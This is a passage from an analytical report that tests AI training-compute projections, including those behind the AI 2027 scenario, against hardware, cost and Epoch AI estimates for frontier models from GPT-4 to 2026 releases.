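The training row covers both pre-training and post-training. Pre-training's share of it falls from 60% in 2024 to 50% in 2025, 40% in 2026, 10% in early 2027 and 5% by the end of 2027.

Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Dean guessed that in 2024 OpenAI had its largest models write trillions of words, filtered out the low-quality text and used the rest to train its reasoning models, o1 and o3. He expected the need for such data to grow along with reinforcement learning.

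Dean could check the row for serving users best. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2024 that the company was generating 100 billion words a day. Dean scaled this up for growth during the year and for the words users type in, and got about 2 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). That agrees with what 75,000 H100s could handle if they ran at 10% of their peak speed. But Dean guessed both the growth factors and the 10%, so the agreement is weak evidence.

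The experiments row covers the smaller runs in which researchers try out new methods. Dean gave them an average of 10,000 H100s in 2024, and only 4 to 6% of the company's compute until the end of 2026. The share then jumps because, in the scenario, AI systems do most of the research by 2027 and need chips to test their ideas. A company with many human researchers could want far more than 6% well before then. If experiments had taken 25% in 2025 instead of 5%, and the difference had come out of training, the training share would have halved and Agent-1 would have used 2e27 FLOP instead of 4e27.

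Dean labelled his forecasts of chip production and distribution "uncertain but informed" and the usage section "a best guess not an informed forecast". In his summary, he warned that the usage section depends much more heavily on the rapid progress in AI 2027 than the chip forecasts do. The table of Agent runs is in a section labelled "informed", which is a bit generous because every figure in the table is multiplied by a share from the usage section.

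### Chips, dates and number formats

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, tested the runs differently, by asking which data centers would exist and which chips they would contain. Dean replied on the forum under the name romeo.

Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, drawing about 1 GW. He counted 500,000 of them as 1.25 million H100e, enough to train a model with about 4e27 FLOP in three or four months. Agent-1 is the same size, but it is already complete in 2026, when the site would be finished. Dean's Agent-1 reaches that size earlier by using half as many chips for about twice as long.

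Nesov put the ceiling for late 2026 at 1e28 FLOP, which would need 2 GW of Blackwell chips. He thought nobody would train on Rubin before the end of that year, and probably not until some way into 2027. Growth would therefore come in steps, with a pause of some months while companies waited for the new chips and built sites for them. For late 2027, he thought training compute above the range of 1e28 to 4e28 FLOP was very unlikely. He concluded that AI 2027's forecast was close to his own highest estimates at some points, but too high in the months between chip generations.

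Dean mostly agreed. He also expected Rubin chips to come into use in early 2027, and he pointed out that AI 2027 has an early version of Agent-2 at 1e28 in late 2026, the same as Nesov's ceiling. That makes 1e28 a fairer test of AI 2027 at the end of 2026 than the 2e28 in the table. Both expected Rubin to be about twice as fast as Blackwell on 16-bit numbers after adjusting for chip size, although Dean had not yet included Nvidia's latest announcements in his forecast.

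Nesov and Dean disagreed slightly about 2027. Nvidia had announced a larger version of Rubin, Rubin Ultra, to follow about a year later, and Nesov saw that as a reason for companies to delay some of their spending. Dean acknowledged that he had written the forecast before he knew about Rubin Ultra. He added that by 2027 in the scenario, AI is speeding up AI research, so OpenBrain would urgently want chips for experiments. That may be right within the scenario, but it means the 2027 figures are no longer independent support for it.

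Comparisons with Dean's path also depend on number format, because Dean counts 16-bit operations. On an H100 or Blackwell chip, the 8-bit count is twice as high. On Rubin it would be a little over three times as high, because Nvidia claimed 3.3 times Blackwell's speed for 8-bit numbers and Nesov expected only about twice the speed for 16-bit ones. Nesov restated his late-2027 range of 1e28 to 4e28 as 3e28 to 1e29 in 8-bit operations. An estimate of a real run that counts 8-bit operations could seem to match Dean's path when the run is a half to a third of the projected size.

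In a separate exchange, Nesov multiplied growth in spending by growth in compute per dollar and estimated that the compute of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55 times a year. Dean replied that his own estimate, based on chip efficiency, chip production and the company's share, was about 3.4. The two methods use different data, so their agreement is some evidence for the company-level rate through 2027. Both expected growth to slow sharply after 2028, to about 1.4 times a year in Nesov's estimate and 1.56 in Dean's.

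Their agreement on the rate is weaker evidence of when a run of a given size would happen. A later LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, projects that models in 2028 will be trained with about 2e28 FLOP, the amount that Dean projected for Agent-2 by March 2027.

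## How outsiders estimate the compute of a closed model

Testing either projection requires training compute figures in FLOP, which the companies with the largest models seldom publish. Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute by calculating it from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, by multiplying the number of chips by their effective speed and the training time, or by inferring it from test scores or cost. When a developer discloses less, estimates depend more on the less reliable methods.

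### Counting operations

During training, each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token of text. That makes 2 FLOP for the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, so each token costs about 6 FLOP per parameter:

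training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published the parameter count (405 billion) and the number of training tokens (15.6 trillion) for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024. Six times the product of these counts is 3.8e25 FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models and is about 1.8 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

The rule is approximate because some parameters do almost no arithmetic. The original Transformer of 2017 had 213 million parameters, but 62 million of them were in tables that only look up words. The rule gives about 9.5e18 FLOP for that model, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7e18. In a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, the tables hold a tiny share of the parameters, so the error is negligible.

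Mixture-of-experts models are a bigger problem because they use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 4 trillion parameters and uses an eighth of them at a time, the correct number for the formula is 500 billion. Someone who knew only the total would overstate the compute eightfold.

Epoch AI prefers this method when it has both inputs, because it doesn't require guessing how efficiently the chips ran. Closed developers usually withhold them.

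### Counting chips and time

Outsiders who know the hardware can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilization and the training time, as Dean did. For example, OpenAI said that training its image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilization, and estimated 8.1e21 FLOP.

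The method works well when the inputs are accurate. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s for around two months. At 40% utilization, that comes to 3.3e25 FLOP, which is within 15% of the figure calculated from the model's parameter count and number of training tokens.

xAI's Grok-3 is a harder case. The company trained it at Colossus, its Memphis data center, which opened with 100,000 H100s. If they all worked on the model for three months at 40% utilization, the run used about 3.1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI publishes 4.6e26, about 1.5 times as much. The table shows what happens when one input changes.

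| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, three months, 40% of 16-bit peak speed | 3.1e26 |
| The same, plus another 100,000 chips for the last month | 4.2e26 |
| The same as the first row, but at 57% of 16-bit peak | 4.5e26 |
| The same as the first row, but at 30% of 8-bit peak | 4.7e26 |
| Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-2 | 3.0e26 |
| Fifteen times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-2 | 4.5e26 |

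Extra chips are an unlikely explanation. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company took 92 days to double the site to 200,000 chips. The original chips were ready around the start of September 2024, so the new ones could not have been running before early December. Pre-training had ended by early January, so xAI would have had to use all of the new chips for Grok-3 almost as soon as it installed them.

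Running time doesn't explain the gap either. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3's successor, Grok 4, took 246 million H100-hours and about 5e26 FLOP to train. At the same FLOP per H100-hour, Grok-3 would have needed about 226 million H100-hours, or 94 days on 100,000 chips, which is close to the three months in the simple calculation.

The difference therefore comes from the speed each chip achieved. Epoch AI's Grok 4 figures imply that each H100 ran at 57% of its 16-bit peak, above the usual range of 30 to 50%. The same speed is 29% of the chip's 8-bit peak, which is unremarkable. xAI either ran its chips unusually well or did some of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers.

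A simpler possibility is that the higher figure came from a comparison with Grok-2. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that pre-training Grok-3 took ten times as much compute as Grok-2, as Tom's Hardware reported, and later said 15 times. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-2, 3.0e25 FLOP, by 10 and 15 gives almost exactly the two estimates for Grok-3. Musk also said that Grok-2 used fewer than 8,000 chips, so his 15 may have compared numbers of chips instead of FLOP. The lower estimate needs fewer unusual assumptions, but the evidence isn't enough to tell which is right, and Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as "often vague". On the half-OOM path, the 1.5-fold difference between the estimates equals about four months of growth.

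Utilization figures are also easy to misuse because some describe a whole company and others a single run. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that xAI was using only about 11% of the capacity of its roughly 500,000 chips, compared with about 40% at other developers. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a summary of that report, attributes the low figure partly to gaps between training jobs and slow communication among tens of thousands of chips. It adds that some teams reran finished tests to make their usage look higher. A flagship run's utilization may differ from the company's 11% average. But multiplying the company's whole stock of chips by 40% could overstate the work those chips did almost fourfold.

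### Working backwards from scores and costs

When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it plots the scores of models whose training compute is known against that compute and fits an S-shaped curve. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the closed model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. It estimated GPT-4o at 3.8e25 and GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 this way.

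Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, withholding those figures and estimating them from the models' scores. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6e25 FLOP, compared with an actual 3.8e25. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0e24 FLOP, the estimate was 4.6e24. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

Those tests probably understate the error for newer models. As training methods improve, a model can reach a given score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute used to train a new one. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores for this reason. It also leaves out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which raise their scores by doing extra computation when they answer. Using these estimates to test either forecast would be circular, because they infer a model's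 compute from its capability. Epoch AI advises excluding such estimates from any study of how compute affects scores.

Cost gives another route. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars, and the formula also works in reverse:

training compute = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, and an H100 costs $3 an hour and runs at 30% of its peak speed, training used about 1.1e25 FLOP. With $90 million, $2 an hour and 50% of peak speed, the estimate rises to 8e25 FLOP. Epoch AI gives a similar range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26, with a central estimate of 3.4e25. These estimates assume that the quoted cost covers only the final run. If it also covers experiments, they could be several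 times too high.

Prices and serving hardware offer clues about a model's size. Larger models cost more to run, so a high price suggests a large model, although it could also reflect a high profit margin. Nesov looked at the memory needed to serve Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 and judged that each probably has several trillion parameters. Even if he is right, estimating training compute also requires knowing how many of those parameters the model uses for each token and how much text it was trained on.

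Sometimes outsiders have little to go on except how a company names its models. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI started from its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supposed that Sonnet 4 might be larger, and reasoned that Opus 4 was larger still. It estimated a range of 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP and recorded 1.5e26.

### How Epoch AI grades its estimates

Epoch AI labels each entry in its database by how far the true value could plausibly be from the recorded one. Each label represents a 90% interval, so about one in ten true values should fall outside their intervals. The last column shows how long compute on the half-OOM path takes to grow by the margin of error.

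| Grade | Error in either direction | Typical evidence | Time on the half-OOM path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | Everything reported, or only utilization missing | about 1 year |
| Likely | 10 times | One or more important details ambiguous | 2 years |
| Speculative | 31 times | Second-hand reports of hardware and duration | about 3 years |

A single Speculative estimate can't show whether the industry is ahead of a projection or behind it. Even a Confident estimate may not settle the question if it is close to the projected value. However, the grades describe the outer limits of the error, and the true value is more likely to be near the middle of the range than at its edge.

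The grade covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects the least certain of the three. A model with well-documented compute can get a poor grade if its developer didn't disclose the parameter count. The database also has fields for upper and lower bounds on training compute, which are more useful than the grade when Epoch AI has filled them in. Its separate list of models above 1e25 FLOP uses different labels and marks Grok-3 as "high-precision", which is generous for a figure based on vague statements.

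Epoch AI also adjusts its figures and changes its definitions. It entered Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2e25 FLOP while Meta was still training the model, and marked the figure preliminary. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which implies 8.4e24 FLOP. Epoch AI raised this estimate to 1.0e25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much.

The grades took their present meaning in June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, so an earlier label may imply a different range. Epoch AI has also narrowed its definition of a frontier model. In September 2025 the term covered models in the top ten by training compute when released, and it now covers only the top five. Growth rates published under the two definitions may describe different groups of models.

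### What to include in the count

Two people can agree on everything that happened in a training run and still report compute totals that differ by a factor of two or more.

Estimates from hardware depend on the assumed number format, and assuming 8-bit instead of 16-bit training doubles the estimated FLOP. Estimates from parameters and tokens avoid this problem because the number of operations doesn't depend on how many bits each one uses. Epoch AI estimates that shorter number formats made training about eight times more efficient over ten years, so part of the historical growth in FLOP came from using fewer bits per operation.

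Reinforcement learning complicates the count because it uses chips less efficiently. The model spends much of this stage writing answers for the training algorithm to score, which depends heavily on memory speed. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilization for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning they give 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix, a sign of how little outsiders know about utilization at this stage. If a developer spends the same chip time on both stages, with 30% utilization in pre-training and 10% in reinforcement learning, including the second stage doubles the chip time but raises the FLOP by only a third.

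A developer may also have used a larger model to produce synthetic data, or trained a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) compares guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, with draft guidelines from the European Commission. It agrees with the Commission that the total should include data curation and the "teacher" models used for distillation. If a developer used 1e25 FLOP to train a model on the outputs of a 5e25 FLOP teacher, the total would be 1e25 without the teacher and 6e25 with it. Epoch AI's database has a separate field for compute used for distillation and synthetic data.

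A new model name does not always mean a new pre-training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. Similarly, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. Grok 4.6's total would include all the compute used to train Grok 4.5, so adding the two models' totals would count the base twice. An estimate of growth between the two releases would count only the additional training.

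### How disclosure declined

Some developers used to publish their training compute. Inflection reported 1e25 FLOP for Inflection-2 in its 2023 announcement, and Meta gave enough detail to calculate Llama 3.1's total. Disclosure was already patchy by then, and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's compute secret. Epoch AI had training compute for 44 of the 70 notable base models it counted for 2023.

Compute estimates have the largest gaps for the companies that matter most to the projections. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had been trained with at least 1e25 FLOP. It marked nine of its estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It gave no figure for eight models, all from OpenAI or Google, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

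Official disclosures haven't filled the gap. SpaceXAI's summary for the European Union reports the amount of training text in bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range that is of little use in the counting formula. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research center that scores developers on openness, gave xAI a score of zero on disclosing how it acquires its data.

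In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, and no 2026 model had a higher published estimate. Neither Epoch AI nor the developers appear to have published a FLOP figure for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.5. Outsiders can time how quickly the OpenAI and Anthropic models respond to long prompts, as Epoch AI did that month, but response times reveal little about the models' training compute.

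### What the silence allows one to infer

The lack of a larger estimate is weak evidence that no larger run took place. Epoch AI thinks the public probably knows about the largest models at any given time, but outsiders may not know how much compute those models used. Developers also train models months before releasing them, and they never release some. Benchmark scores stopped being a usable guide to compute once the leading models became reasoning models. This happened at about the time the record estimate stopped rising, so the plateau in the published figures could come partly from the way outsiders make estimates.

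A more capable model did not necessarily take more compute to train, either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 learned from more data in pre-training than any earlier model, but that testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. An unusually strong model could come from a huge training run, better methods or long reinforcement learning on an older base model.

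A company's total stock of chips sets an upper limit on the size of its training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had used all of them to train one model for three months at 40% utilization, the run would have used about 5.4e27 FLOP. OpenAI therefore could not have done a three-month run of 1e28 at that time, even at the top of Epoch AI's range for its chips. A run of 4e27, the size of Dean's Agent-1, was possible in principle, but would have taken about three-quarters of OpenAI's chips for three months, or a little over a quarter of them for the eight months in Dean's schedule. The 5.4e27 ceiling is about 11 times Grok 4's 5e26, a difference of roughly two years of growth on the half-OOM path.

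## Estimated training runs by developer, from GPT-4 to late 2026

Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. Of those that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have released since GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the only one whose developer published enough detail to determine its training compute. Epoch AI has estimated the compute of most of the others released up to mid-2025. For 2026, the evidence is press reports, remarks by executives and calculations by outsiders.

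Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* republishes Epoch AI's database and sorts the compute figures into those the developer reported and those Epoch AI estimated. The estimated group mixes figures calculated from known chips with figures inferred from test scores, so the table below separates them. "Disclosed" means the developer published the total or enough numbers to calculate it. "Estimated" means Epoch AI worked from hardware, cost or company statements. "Guessed" means Epoch AI relied mainly on test scores or comparisons with other models. Most of the dates and grades come from *Compute-intensive models*, a public table from the same database.

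| Model | Developer | Released | FLOP | Basis | Status | Epoch AI's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 2.1e25 | Reported chips and duration | Estimated | Speculative |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | Dec 2023 | 5.0e25 | Test scores, assumed hardware | Guessed | Speculative |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | Feb 2024 | 1.6e25 | Test scores | Guessed | Speculative |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | Mar 2024 | 1.6e25 | Test scores | Guessed | Speculative |
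| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8e25 | Test scores | Guessed | Speculative |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Jun 2024 | 3.6e25 | Test scores | Guessed | Speculative |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Jul 2024 | 3.8e25 | Parameters and tokens | Disclosed | Confident |
| Grok-2 | xAI | Aug 2024 | 3.0e25 | Company statements | Estimated | Confident |
| Grok-3 | xAI | Feb 2025 | 4.6e26 | Chips, duration, company statements | Estimated | Confident |
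| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Feb 2025 | 3.4e25 | Cost | Estimated | Likely |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Feb 2025 | 6.4e25 | Test scores | Guessed | Low-precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | In training, mid-2025 | 5.2e25 | Parameters and tokens | Estimated | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | Comparison with other models | Guessed | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Jul 2025 | 5e26 | Scaled up from Grok-3 | Estimated | None given |

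The grades for GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth use the simpler labels of the 1e25 list. GPT-4's "Speculative" grade is harsher than Epoch AI's own note on the entry, which gives a 90% interval of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP.

The estimates for other developers are too low to affect the top of the table. The highest of them on Epoch AI's list is 3.6e25, for GLM-4-Plus from the Chinese company Zhipu.

Only three models in the table are above 1e26 FLOP, the first of which was Grok-3. Epoch AI calculated that if trends continued, there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. That projection covers only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, so the small number so far may be due more to secrecy than to a lack of large runs.

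### xAI

Epoch AI's two highest estimates are for Grok-3 and Grok 4, and the Grok 4 estimate depends on the Grok-3 one. Epoch AI estimated 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4 by starting from what it knew about Grok-3's training and assuming how far xAI had scaled it up, so any error in the Grok-3 figure carries over. That many hours would occupy 200,000 H100s for 51 days, or 100,000 for 102 days. If Grok-3 used 3.1e26 FLOP, as the simple calculation from its chips suggests, and Grok 4 used 8% more, Grok 4 used about 3.3e26 FLOP.

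Epoch AI estimated that the Grok 4 run cost $490 million. It got the same answer from rental prices of about $2 per chip-hour and from hardware depreciation plus electricity. But both calculations start from the 246 million H100-hours, so their agreement supports the price per hour but not the size of the run.

xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training, which is hard to square with Epoch AI's total. If pre-training used 4.6e26 FLOP, like Grok-3, and reinforcement learning used the same again, Grok 4 would have needed more than 9e26. Epoch AI's figure leaves only about 4e25 for everything beyond Grok-3's compute.

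There are at least two ways to reconcile them. Grok 4's pre-training may have been smaller than Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3, at perhaps 2.5e26 FLOP, with a further 2.5e26 for reinforcement learning. Alternatively, xAI may have been comparing chip time, in which case the less efficient reinforcement-learning stage might have increased total FLOP by only about a third. That would bring the total to about 6e26, close to Epoch AI's figure, but the run would need far more than 246 million H100-hours. A fair range for Grok 4 is 3.3e26 to 9e26.

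SpaceXAI does not appear to have given a FLOP figure for its 2026 models Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. Readers commenting on *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post from spring 2026, cite Musk as saying that Grok 4.20 has 500 billion parameters and that xAI was training models of 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters at Colossus 2.

Nesov supplies a way to turn those sizes into compute in the same comments. He assumes that about one parameter in eight is active for each token, and that a developer would train on about 120 tokens for each active parameter. Putting these into the counting formula gives

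training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × (120 × active parameters) = 720 × (active parameters)²

A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 1.25 trillion active ones, which gives 1.1e27 FLOP. Another commenter objected that recent open models activate a much smaller share, around one in 20 for most and one in 30 for the Chinese model Kimi K2. The assumed share greatly affects the result because the calculation squares the number of active parameters.

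| Total parameters | 1 in 8 active | 1 in 20 active | 1 in 30 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion | 4.1e26 FLOP | 6.5e25 | 2.9e25 |
| 10 trillion | 1.1e27 | 1.8e26 | 8e25 |

Nesov thinks developers should train sparser models on more text per active parameter, roughly twice as much when one in 30 parameters is active, which would double the figures in the last column. Even then, the 10-trillion model would have used less compute than Grok 4, so we can't conclude from Musk's figures that xAI has beaten its own record. On Nesov's assumptions, the 6-trillion model would have used slightly less compute than Grok 4, and only the 10-trillion model clearly more.

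### OpenAI

Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. At 6.4e25 FLOP, GPT-4.5 would have used only three times as much compute as GPT-4, while Grok-3 is listed at 22 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI itself seems doubtful, because it groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as "next-generation" models in its reasoning about Claude Opus 4. Nesov guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on about 100,000 H100s at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, which gives about 3e26 FLOP. Dean gave the same figure for the largest pre-training run OpenAI could manage in 2024. That figure is 4.7 times Epoch AI's estimate, just inside the 90% error range Epoch AI found when it tested its score-based method.

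OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that market pressure made OpenAI release GPT-5 before it had scaled up post-training. Epoch AI gave no FLOP figure, but the comparison implies that GPT-5 used less than 6.4e25 or 3e26 FLOP, depending on which figure for GPT-4.5 is right. Either way, GPT-5 used less compute than Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier.

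Outsiders have tried to infer the size of GPT-5 and its successors from the machines that serve them. Nesov's method assumes that a model runs efficiently if its parameters fill no more than half of the fast memory in one group of closely linked chips, with the rest holding data for users' requests. At one byte per parameter, a server with eight H100s and 0.64 TB of memory could efficiently serve a model with about 300 billion parameters. He puts GPT-5 between 300 billion and 900 billion, since OpenAI may have accepted some inefficiency to get a better model. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has about 14 TB and could efficiently serve a model with 7 trillion parameters. He therefore guessed that the model OpenAI was developing in spring 2026 under the name Spud had 6 to 7 trillion.

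The commenter who questioned Nesov's sparsity assumption also disagreed with him about memory. Newer chips can work with half a byte per parameter, which doubles the size of model that fits, and the commenter put GPT-5 at about 2 trillion parameters. The commenter also pointed out that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had used a 2-trillion-parameter "GPT-MoE" as an example in a 2026 presentation, with context windows that matched GPT-5's. Nesov thought the example was a holdover from GPT-4. Their estimates of GPT-5's size differ by a factor of two to seven, and neither determines the training compute without the number of tokens.

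Nesov guessed that Spud's training used about 1e27 FLOP. He later wrote that GPT-5.5 had possibly reached 1.3e27 FLOP, or that its base model would reach that level with more training in GPT-5.6. OpenAI does not appear to have published anything that could confirm or refute these estimates.

Among the 2026 models, only GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has had its training hardware described in press reports. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on 100,000 chips at the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. 72news.ru's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra и объявила эру сильного ИИ*, citing Axios, reports more than 100,000 chips and describes the cluster as the largest in OpenAI's history.

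Neither outlet converts this into FLOP. If the chips were GB200s, the Blackwell type that Infobae uses for its power calculations, each would count as 2.5 H100e, and 100,000 of them would have a peak speed of 2.5e20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

| Utilization (share of 16-bit peak) | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.8e26 FLOP | 7.8e26 |
| 40% | 7.8e26 | 1.0e27 |
| 50% | 9.7e26 | 1.3e27 |
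| 57%, as Epoch AI's Grok 4 figures imply | 1.1e27 | 1.5e27 |

Every estimate in the table is above Epoch AI's 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4. Measured in chip time, which requires no assumption about utilization, Astra would have taken 540 to 720 million H100e-hours, or 2.2 to 2.9 times as many as Grok 4. Nesov calculated in 2025 that the first 100,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene could train a model with about 1e27 FLOP, which agrees with the middle of the table.

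The length of the run is the weakest input. Infobae gives no source for the 90 to 120 days, and its cost range can't confirm them because it is just the chip-hours multiplied by a rental price of $2.50 to $3.50 an hour. The period might include pauses or leave out some of the reinforcement learning. The estimate also depends on the type of chip. If OpenAI had used H100s, the run would have taken 216 to 288 million H100-hours, about the same as Grok 4, but H100s are unlikely at Abilene, which Nesov expected OpenAI to fill with Blackwell chips.

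The reports are good enough to confirm Epoch AI's expectation that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because even the lowest figure in the table is nearly twice Nesov's higher guess for GPT-4.5.

According to Infobae, Huang expects OpenAI's next model to train on 400,000 chips at once, which could fill the whole Abilene site. He gave no start date or duration, but a run of 90 to 120 days on that many chips at 40% utilization would use 3.1e27 to 4.1e27 FLOP.

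### Google

Google has probably done more training that outsiders can't see than any other developer. Epoch AI's last FLOP figure for a Gemini model is for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of 5e25 FLOP for the previous model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, combines test scores with what it calls "guesstimates" about the hardware. Its database lists 57,000 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Google rates each chip at about 275 trillion operations a second, so at 40% utilization they would take about three months to perform 5e25 operations. The estimate is therefore physically plausible, but the chip count is itself a guess.

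Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.5 Pro used about a third as much training compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra. That could be right, since Pro is the middle size in Google's range, or it could be an artefact of estimating compute from test scores.

For Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI says only that training probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP, because the models perform at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google had plenty of chips. Any frontier model would exceed that threshold. Google does not appear to have given a FLOP figure for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 4 Argon either.

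Nesov expects Google's chips to allow much larger models eventually, because a system of seventh-generation TPUs links 9,216 chips with 192 GB of memory each. But he doubts that Gemini 3 could have relied on these chips, because Google and its customers were installing most of them in 2026. Public information doesn't settle whether Google has done a larger training run than Grok 4's.

### Anthropic

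Anthropic's models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet appear to have used much less training compute than xAI's. Epoch AI's estimates for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet range from 1.6e25 to 3.6e25 FLOP, no more than twice GPT-4's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave these estimates some support when he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train" and denied that its training had involved a larger or more expensive model. His denial rules out a larger teacher model that accounted for most of the compute.

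The estimates begin to diverge with Claude Opus 4. Nesov thinks the later Claude Mythos 5 used at most about four times the pre-training compute of Opus 4. Since he estimates 1.3e27 for Mythos 5, Opus 4 would have used at least 3.2e26, well above the 2e26 at the top of Epoch AI's range. Neither Nesov nor Epoch AI has inside information, and there is no good way to choose between their estimates.

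Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its test results encouraged the belief that it was a larger kind of model. According to a LessWrong post, *Reevaluating AI 2027 timelines, takeoff, alignment, and China*, the length of task that models could complete at a fixed success rate rose from 38 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, then to 186 minutes for Mythos Preview two months later. The post treats Mythos separately when it fits trends to models the size of Opus and Sonnet. But the jump can't be used to estimate compute, since better methods could have produced some or all of it.

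Nesov's 1.3e27 doesn't depend on test results. He worked it out from electric power, in three steps:

- The leading AI companies each had about 1 to 2 GW of computing capacity in late 2025, counting both research and serving users.
- A training run might use 300 MW of this, enough for about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Either set performs about 4e20 operations a second in 8-bit numbers.
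- Three months at 40% utilization gives 1.3e27 FLOP.

This is a guess about what Anthropic could have done, based on nothing specific to Mythos. The 300 MW is an assumption, equal to 15 to 30% of the company's supposed total. Nesov also checked the estimate with the formula based on model size. A run of 1e27 FLOP would suit a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters, which would fit within a total of 5 to 10 trillion, and he guessed a total of about 10 trillion for Mythos. He added that the active number was probably a bit lower, about 800 billion, to limit the cost of running the model. At 120 tokens per active parameter, 800 billion gives only 4.6e26 FLOP, less than Grok 4. So this check supports 1.3e27 only if Anthropic trained the model on much more text than that ratio calls for.

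His figure also needs converting before it can be compared with the others, because he based it on 40% of the chips' 8-bit speed. The total for 200,000 H100s over three months depends on how much work each chip did.

| Convention | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 40% of 8-bit peak (Nesov) | 1.3e27 FLOP |
| The speed implied by Epoch AI's Grok 4 figures | 8.9e26 |
| 30% of 16-bit peak (Dean) | 4.7e26 |

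Three months on 200,000 H100s is about 440 million H100-hours, 1.8 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If Nesov is right about the hardware, Mythos was a larger run than Grok 4, but by less than the factor of 2.6 between their compute estimates of 1.3e27 and 5e26 FLOP.

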